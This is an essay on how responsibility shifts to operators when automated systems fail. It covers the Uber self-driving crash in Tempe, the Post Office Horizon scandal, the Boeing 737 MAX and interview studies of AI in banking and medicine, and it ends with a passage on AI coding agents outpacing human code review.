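On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

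| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", each time discarding the record of her movement | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
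| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez had a clear line of sight and the street had lights. Investigators who went there at the same time of night found the road much brighter than it looks in the car's video. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start responding. The lower figure assumes that the driver would not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The estimate seems slightly too strict. This car could brake to a stop from 44 miles an hour in about 70 feet, so the driver could have started nearly a second later and still stopped in time, but Vasquez looked up too late even for that.

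When Elish wrote, it was unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the car's monitoring screen. Vasquez told investigators it was the screen. The NTSB found that nobody had touched the screen in the minutes before the crash, and that one of her accounts had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

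Uber's decisions had left the safety driver as almost the only safeguard. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The designers also made the car wait a second before braking in an emergency, because they feared that false alarms would make it swerve or brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors,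 but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got similar results on a closed track. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been early enough to help even a distracted driver.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the safety drivers but seldom looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked footage of Vasquez, who received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

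The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. The agency says it does not assign fault or blame, but people who read only the sentence on probable cause will learn about the driver's phone and not about Uber's role.

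Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was likely not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, whose full term ran until July 2026. On the website of the radio show Armstrong & Getty, *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) reports that she also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies,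 while Uber faced no criminal charges. Announcing the plea, the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available".

### From control to blame

Mitchell's statement shows how the law can treat the person in the seat as the driver even when software is driving. Aviation has a longer history of this. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. Elish points out that this wording has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying, and that courts have consistently upheld it. The rule did not govern a French plane over the Atlantic, but she takes it as an example of a general habit of leaving formal responsibility with the pilot even as control spreads across the system.

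An autopilot, by contrast, meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then crashes, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by that standard, and Elish concludes that the human is the only component that could have failed. The same reasoning fits the Tempe crash, although nobody had certified Uber's software, because the federal government had no standards for such systems. The car held back the brakes as designed, while Vasquez departed from the design, which relied on a human to step in.

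It can make sense to keep a human formally in command. Somebody on a plane has to be able to decide without a debate, and Elish agrees that people can answer for their conduct in a way that machines cannot. She complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. Porter and colleagues argue that a role's duties should be achievable. Someone watching the road can brake within two to four seconds, but people may not be able to stay attentive through a whole shift in which nothing happens, if Bainbridge was right that attention fails after about half an hour.

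### Does the idea hold up?

The Tempe crash is a weaker case for Elish's thesis than it appeared when she wrote. The show was streaming before the car reached the public road, so fading attention on that trip cannot explain why Vasquez was not watching. She may have learned to trust the car by completing the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also calls her long glance on the first loop deliberate. She knew her job was to watch the road and could have done it, so by the previous section's argument she deserves blame.

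Uber's managers deserve blame too. They rarely checked whether drivers were breaking the phone rule, but those checks had still caught 18 who were. The managers had good reason to expect more violations, yet they left one person alone in each car. If blame was misplaced in Tempe, it was because Vasquez was prosecuted and the company was not.

The other operators have better excuses than Vasquez. Those at Three Mile Island acted reasonably on what their instruments showed them, so they are almost completely excused under the knowledge condition. The Air France pilots fall between them and Vasquez. At first they had a correct warning and had been trained in the remedy, but later the alarm sounded when they responded correctly. Elish accepts that these operators made mistakes. She says that concentrating on those mistakes overlooks the wider causes, and the investigators' own lists of causes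 support her.

Those lists also count against part of her argument, because all three official investigations criticised design, training or management as well as the operators. The press criticised the technology too. Elish's own references include a 2018 article whose headline says that Uber's software "utterly failed". When the NTSB published its findings the next year, WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) put the car's failure in the headline, and Fortune (2019) quoted the finding that the car's designers had not considered jaywalkers. So blame may fall on the operator mainly in the first weeks, when a police chief or a plant's press office knows more than anyone else speaking publicly.

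Blaming Vasquez did not protect Uber's programme much. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Elish did not test whether companies face less scrutiny when there is an operator to blame, which would have to be true for blame to shield a technology.

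Elish's cases also cannot show how common the pattern is. She chose well-known accidents in which she thought it appeared, and quoted a handful of headlines for each. She discusses one exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because the harm came to light only after months of inquiry and because they could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one case. A proper test would take every accident of some kind over a period, including little-known ones, and record who was blamed.

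A later case from outside her sample does fit. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a partially automated driving system, left a Los Angeles freeway at 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and killed two people. TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist* describes the prosecution of the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, as probably the first American felony case against someone using such a system. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The victims' families sued both him and Tesla. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the outlet that one could argue Tesla's engineers should know people will come to trust such systems too much. In both Tempe and Los Angeles, the person in the driver's seat faced the criminal charge. Two prosecutions are too few to establish a rule, and both drivers had failed in a clear duty.

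The evidence supports a narrower claim than Elish's. An operator can remain formally in command long after a machine has taken over the work, and investigators can then attribute a failure to the operator even when designers and managers made it likely. Whether the operator takes most of the blame depends on how much the public learns about the designers' and managers' decisions, and whether the operator deserves it depends on what he could see and do. The claim that blaming the operator protects the technology remains unproven.

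In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with earlier disasters and discuss who gets the job of preventing harm. They argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and did not act on them, so these were not freak accidents. They also stress that an accident can happen when every component works as specified, as the airliner's computer and Uber's braking software arguably did. In their view, many current approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to end users or front-line developers. Their examples include monitoring after release and tools for interpreting a model's output, which leave operators and users to spot the danger. Uber's plan for Tempe relied on the safety driver in the same way.

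Including developers extends the idea beyond Elish's operators. A junior engineer who has to make a model safe may have no say over its deadline or its use, and can be almost as badly placed as a safety driver. Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they recommend generally assuming that operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can. That assumption fits the control room and the cockpit, but not the car in Tempe. Their account of Boeing's 737 MAX-8, which regulators grounded after fatal crashes, describes a more serious failure upstream than any of Elish's cases, because pilots were never told of key differences in one of the aircraft's new systems.

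## What happens when people upstream know of a fault and people downstream do not?

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who knew that she had to watch the road, the pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash had never heard of the software that was pushing its nose down. In Britain, people who ran local post offices spent years repaying money that their accounting system wrongly showed as missing, while employees of the system's supplier knew that it could make such errors. In both the Boeing and post office cases, somebody upstream had information that would have cleared the workers or at least made their mistakes look very different.

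### False shortfalls at the Post Office

A subpostmaster runs a branch under a contract with the Post Office, which the British government owns. In September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system that records each transaction and works out how much cash and stock the branch should have. Suppose Horizon's figure for cash is £12,000, but the subpostmaster counts £10,000. Somebody may have stolen £2,000, a clerk may have paid out too much, or Horizon may have recorded a payment twice. She can recount the cash and question the clerk, but she can't check whether Horizon recorded a payment twice without seeing how it arrived at its figure.

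In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of its final report, the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show illusory losses and gains. The version that replaced the first in 2010 had the same weakness, and employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew it. Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at the very least should have known of the fault in the first version. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

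A bug in Horizon had left wrong figures in the accounts of about 60 branches. A note of a 2010 meeting, which emerged in later litigation, suggests why nobody told them. It listed the risks of the bug becoming widely known, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and an effect on court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its data. One proposed repair was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into a branch's accounts, but the note warned that this could raise questions about tampering.

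The Post Office denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The denial removed the subpostmaster's best alternative explanation for a cash shortfall, because if only people in the branch could alter the record, one of them must be responsible. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, publicly contradicted the Post Office's claim in 2015. The Post Office conceded the point during litigation, and in 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert and alter transactions.

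Helpline staff often told subpostmasters who phoned that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, has described a shortfall that doubled on the screen as she followed the helpline's instructions. The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated Horizon's figure as proof of such a loss. In 2019, after thousands of people had paid, the High Court ruled that the Post Office had to prove that a loss had one of these causes.

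Subpostmasters also had to declare that their accounts balanced before the branch could go on trading. A subpostmaster who could neither find missing money nor replace it could either stop trading or sign a declaration she knew was untrue, which exposed her to a charge of false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to that offence to avoid a charge of theft. A software error could therefore lead an honest person to sign a false document, which then looked like evidence of dishonesty.

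Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office brought prosecutions in England and Wales that relied on Horizon data. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and the technical records that could have cleared the defendants belonged to it or its supplier. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought the cases, and continued to do so for some years after 2013.

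About 1,000 people faced prosecution. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that courts did not convict 50 to 60 of them, while The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* describes all 1,000 as convicted. Williams wrote of "many hundreds" of wrongful convictions and of many thousands of people whom the Post Office wrongly held responsible for losses. He saw a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

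### Why the courts believed the computer

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law once required a party relying on a statement in a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

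The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it was.

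The Law Commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Horizon's errors fitted neither description, because they produced plausible sums in ordinary-looking accounts. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect and reports that the Post Office had itself argued for the change in the law.

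The defendant only has to show that the system "may not have been working", but even that requires some evidence, which an article in Computer Weekly points out is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The subpostmaster had only a till and a telephone number. In a parliamentary debate in February 2026, one speaker said that the presumption that the system was working had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

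It isn't clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. The blog Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that nobody appears to have formally invoked it, although it may have influenced the proceedings. The Post Office also had witnesses to vouch for its evidence. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that the inquiry heard of prosecution witnesses who changed their statements at the Post Office's prompting, and of lawyers who hid evidence that would have made prosecutions unsafe. A court that demanded proof of Horizon's reliability might therefore have received false proof. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports a similar warning from the ministry that new rules on evidence would not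 deal with intentional failures to disclose.

The ministry is right about that, but it is not a reason to keep the presumption. Under the presumption, defendants had to raise the first doubt about Horizon, and because its faults were concealed, they had no evidence with which to do so. If prosecutors had needed to establish Horizon's reliability in every case, someone would have had to ask Fujitsu for its error records each time, and the defence could have tested any false answer.

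Bringing back section 69 could be impractical, because its old wording could cover every text message and digital evidence now appears in a great many prosecutions, from fraud and rape to driving offences. The ministry has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a plagiarism detector. The reform would not apply to photographs, messages or breathalyser readouts.

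On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only where nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that she did so after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since 2009, had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He thought this might be right, but said it left in place "the absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable. He also cited a letter in which she had described stricter practice abroad. In Germany, for example, a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output.

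In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. Any new rule will have to answer that question. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with the modest aim of encouraging compliance with existing conditions. As of 9 September 2026, the ministry's page still had no summary of responses to its consultation, which closed in April 2025.

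### Convictions, redress and blame in 2026

More than 100 people had successfully appealed against Horizon convictions before Parliament passed a law in May 2024 quashing the rest. The Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under that law by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). A further 174 people had not answered the ministry's letters. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many were too traumatised and mistrustful to deal with official letters about their convictions.

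*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), a government release, puts compensation payments at about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, up from £1,176 million the previous August. The biggest scheme, for people who had repaid false shortfalls, had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 since, so most victims were still uncounted more than a year after the High Court ruled that Horizon was unreliable. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute, but when The Justice Gap reported on the compensation, it had paid nothing towards the expected £2 billion cost, so the public was paying for the errors.

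The inquiry's first volume dealt with the victims and redress, and official findings about individual culpability are still to come. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* reports that in July 2026 Williams was still completing the other five volumes and thought they should appear together. Police had by then interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but could miss that date by up to five years unless their team doubles in size. Nobody upstream is therefore likely to stand trial before 2028, although some subpostmasters went to prison in the 2000s.

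### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of an old aircraft, entered service in 2017 with larger engines mounted further forward. The engines tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

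Boeing left any explanation of MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and describing a powerful new system might have made that harder to defend. During development, Boeing made MCAS able to move the tail about four times as far and extended it to lower speeds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided on pilot training did not learn that MCAS would work at lower speeds, and they agreed to omit it from the training material. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Boeing had also found in 2017 that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

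A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and the captain had countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The previous evening, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that referred pilots to an existing emergency procedure without naming MCAS, though it named the system in a message to airlines a few days later. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, although its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

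The second crash killed 157 people near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crews were blamed from the start. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. A month later Sam Graves, a senior congressman, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation. The criticism had some basis. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, which is partly why they could not turn the tail by hand, and American and French investigators later complained that the Ethiopian accident report paid too little attention to the crew.

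*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper on control and accountability by Grote, Parker and Crowston, goes too far the other way in saying that the pilots were unable to override the software. The Lion Air crew of the previous evening did override it, but they had an extra person to help them think and did not know what they were overriding. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, which is a lot to expect of someone facing several alarms and a system that the manual doesn't describe.

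Responsibility later shifted to Boeing and, to a lesser degree, to the FAA. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, among them reliance on one sensor, missing documentation, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A US House committee mainly blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, along with weak oversight. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it for airlines. Later that year Boeing accepted liability for compensating the Ethiopian victims' families. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the government's request.

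Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots who dealt with the FAA. His lawyers told the jury that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed. The jury acquitted him in 2022. If his lawyers were right, the information never reached him from inside Boeing, and he was the person closest to the regulator when the deception came out.

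### What moved the blame upstream

| | Horizon | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have found the fault | Fujitsu, from its error records; the Post Office, by comparing complaints | Boeing, from its own tests; the FAA, with a full account of the final design |
| What the worker could see | A total that did not match the cash | Several alarms and a nose that kept dropping |
| Who had to prove something | In practice, the subpostmaster | In practice, whoever wanted the aircraft grounded |
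| What moved the blame | Journalism, group litigation, an inquiry and a television drama | Flight data, a second crash, and documents that Congress and prosecutors obtained |
| Time taken | About 20 years from the rollout to the High Court's ruling | Less than five months from the first crash to the grounding |

The Post Office could have become suspicious without any engineering knowledge. Each subpostmaster knew about only one branch, but the Post Office received complaints from all over the country, starting almost as soon as it had installed the system. A manager who counted them would have had to conclude either that theft had suddenly risen among people with clean records or that the new software was faulty. So even Post Office staff who didn't know about the bugs could have found out, and on most accounts of culpable ignorance that is enough to blame them.

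Both organisations also treated the system as sound until somebody showed otherwise. The courts formally presumed this of Horizon. No such rule applied to the 737 MAX, but two days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already grounded the plane, the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. It grounded the plane the next day, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two flights.

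A second crash could do this because aviation accidents are public. Flight recorders survive, governments investigate, and anyone can notice that two new aircraft of the same model have crashed within five months. Horizon failed far more often than MCAS, but each failure looked like a private dispute about one person's till, and a guilty plea could make it look like a solved crime. Outsiders put the cases together. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and a campaign group formed that year eventually took the claims of about 555 subpostmasters to the High Court.

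Journalism and the number of subpostmasters affected were not enough to stop the prosecutions, which continued for four years after those first stories. The litigation added the power to compel disclosure, which produced Fujitsu's records of known errors and the truth about remote access. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the House of Lords in the March debate that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon, as Parallel Parliament records. An individual subpostmaster could not have matched that. The European Union's new product liability law responds to the same imbalance by letting courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. The public inquiry could not summon witnesses until 2021, when it gained that power after subpostmasters protested.

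The High Court ruled against Horizon in December 2019 on conclusive evidence, but most of the people with convictions were not cleared until 2024, when Parliament quashed the remaining convictions. The police set up their national investigation in the same month. The evidence had already established who was at fault, but it took public anger after a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, to make the government act on it at scale.

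In an older case that fits the pattern, the Royal Air Force found two dead pilots grossly negligent after their Chinook helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994. Arbuthnot recalls in *CW@60* that he defended the verdict as a defence minister until Tony Collins, a Computer Weekly journalist, persuaded him that it broke the air force's own rules. Clearing the pilots took 16 years. The journalist who broke the Horizon story got it from Collins, so one persistent reporter helped bring about both corrections, which suggests that luck plays a part in which cases get corrected.

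Grote and colleagues point out that somebody with control can pass accountability to somebody without control. The Post Office did this when it used its contract and the criminal courts to make subpostmasters answer for faults in its own system. Boeing's conduct is less clear-cut, because it kept pilots ignorant to save on training, and the crews' exposure to blame was a by-product.

### How typical are these cases?

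Neither case shows how often people upstream conceal a fault while people downstream take the blame. Both are famous because the blame eventually moved. If it had stayed with the subpostmasters, several hundred of them would still be recorded as dishonest, and there would have been no scandal. Such cases may be common or rare, but nobody can count them from court files that record a conviction and describe the computer as reliable.

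One possible example, an earlier program called Capture that subpostmasters used in the 1990s, came to light only because of Horizon. Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the known cases include 29 prosecutions and that no court had overturned a Capture conviction by early 2026. The first case to reach the Court of Appeal is that of Patricia Owen, who was convicted by a jury in 1998 of stealing £6,000 and died in 2003. The Post Office is opposing the appeal. After more than 25 years, few of the other subpostmasters will have kept the documents that might clear them.

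The Horizon figures are also a poor measure of how often the software was wrong. Parliament quashed convictions by category, without examining each case, because individual appeals would have taken too long. Some of those people may have taken money. That is acceptable for the sake of clearing the innocent, but it means the 611 quashed convictions can't all be counted as proven software errors.

When a developer finds a fault and warns its customers the same week, little record remains beyond a bulletin, so we cannot judge from two scandals how often this happens. Both organisations were also unusual, since few companies can prosecute the people who use their systems, as the Post Office did, and few industries investigate failures as thoroughly as aviation does.

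## What do studies of working decision chains find?

Researchers who interview workers, read contracts or count approvals can describe decision chains in which nobody has yet been blamed, as well as those known for accidents or scandals. Their studies cover bank lending, medicine, shift work and software written by AI systems.

### Three positions for an AI system

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used an AI system in their jobs. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five were in what the researchers call management, a group that ranged from two crew members at a multinational chain to a recruiting director. The researchers chose these fields because the AI had a different place in the decision in each one. The interviews took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half, and each worker demonstrated the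 system.

The first author labelled passages in the transcripts with 102 defined codes, such as being unable to override an output. A second person independently coded part of the material, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1). The team then grouped the codes and compared the workplaces by who issued the decision, who could influence or contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences if it failed. The main findings come from this comparison, which the team developed through discussion, so the kappa does not measure their reliability.

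| Position of the AI | Where | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician, who may use the AI's suggestion | Their own decision | Warnings about when the system is unreliable |
| Arbiter | Finance | The system, which approves or refuses the loan | Explaining the system's decision to the customer | Reasons the customer can act on, and a way to register exceptions |
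| Manager | Management | The system sets the default, which workers are expected to follow | Departing from the default | A view of how the system allocates work, and a way to challenge it |

The bank employees were in much the same position as the invented loan officer. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two clients who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem. The managers thought the system had not taken these circumstances into account, but it gave them little opportunity to add the information.

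Workers under a managerial system had more room to act, but they faced pressure to follow it. The recruiting director could reject the software's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He has less explaining to do after following a bad recommendation than after rejecting a good one. When someone checked on the crew members and nagged them to follow the system, they complied for a while, then went back to what they preferred. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work.

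Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for when workers stay accountable for outcomes after some or all authority has moved to an AI system. They found it most clearly in the banks. It resembles the responsibility-authority double bind that safety researchers described in nuclear plants, except that a machine has the authority the worker lacks.

The bank still has authority over loan refusals, because it installed the underwriting system and limited what its staff could change. To the employee, the system seems to make the decision, but anyone asking who deserves blame for a bad refusal has to look at the bank's choices. Lee and colleagues could not examine those choices, because they interviewed no system designers, no customers and none of the people who decided to adopt the systems.

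They also define accountability broadly, counting anyone who has to justify a decision, explain it or absorb its consequences, so an employee who has to face a disappointed customer counts as accountable. The bank employees they quote describe awkward conversations, and none of them mentions discipline, lost pay or a lawsuit. The study is good evidence that some workers have to answer for decisions they did not make, but it does not show that they are punished for them.

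Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each position occurred mainly in one field, so they can't tell whether the bank employees' difficulties came from the AI's position or from something specific to lending. Studying a bank that used its underwriting system only for advice, or a hospital whose software decided alone, would help separate these explanations. The arbiter position probably isn't limited to these five Americans, since the German loan consultants studied by Strich and colleagues were in the same position.

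### The clinician as a liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that having the final decision can expose a clinician to liability, although the doctors seem to have the best arrangement in the table because they make the decision they answer for. The paper's fear is that clinicians will absorb legal liability for AI recommendations the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Suppose software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The argument then runs roughly as follows.

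1. The clinician can accept the recommendation or replace it with a decision of her own. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.
2. She is badly placed to judge the recommendation. She may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment.
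3. If the patient comes to harm, it is easier for him to sue over the clinician's negligence than to sue the software company.
4. Her employer pays the damages, but only because a court has found the clinician at fault.
5. She could seek a contribution from the company, but she would have to establish that it was liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

The first step describes existing guidance. The second draws on research into automation bias and the difficulty of supervising machines, although the insulin case is hypothetical. The remaining steps are predictions from English law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient must prove that a product was defective, and software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product. If the software comes with hardware, the court considers whether it was defective when supplied, so later updates are irrelevant. This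 is a plausible reading of the statute, but Lawton and colleagues cite no judgment against a clinician who relied on AI. Instead, they draw a comparison with cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, and they predict that British law would still hold the driver liable.

The third step is the weakest. Suing the clinician may be easier than suing the company, but the patient still has to show that she was negligent. If she followed an approved tool and nothing about the case looked odd, a court might decide that she had acted reasonably, and the patient would bear the loss himself. The fourth step also limits the clinician's burden, because the hospital pays and she is left with the finding of fault and the stress that comes with it. Those are still serious harms. Lawton and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often feel responsible for incidents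 with organisational causes, and that some suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress afterwards.

*Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) reports several researchers' prediction that doctors will be unrealistically expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes liability for injuries as complex and still evolving.

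Most of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought vendors and healthcare providers should share the monitoring of AI systems, and several thought users should do most of it because they owe a duty of care to the patient. One did not want to leave vendors "to mark their own homework". Monitoring a system is different from being liable for its mistakes, but a radiologist who monitors one will find it harder to plead ignorance later. Health professionals in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for a harmful decision. They thought AI made responsibility harder to assign but did not remove it.

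Healthcare systems may not be monitoring their AI properly. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts and found that healthcare systems defined the tasks of maintaining and monitoring AI poorly, performed them inconsistently and undervalued them. They use "responsibility vacuum" to mean work that no one clearly owns. Two other researchers have since used the phrase differently, to describe one person owning far too much of the work.

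### Approving more than anyone can read

Software companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, to write code. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged into the main program. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that the reviewer's approval loses its meaning when agents produce changes faster than people can check them.

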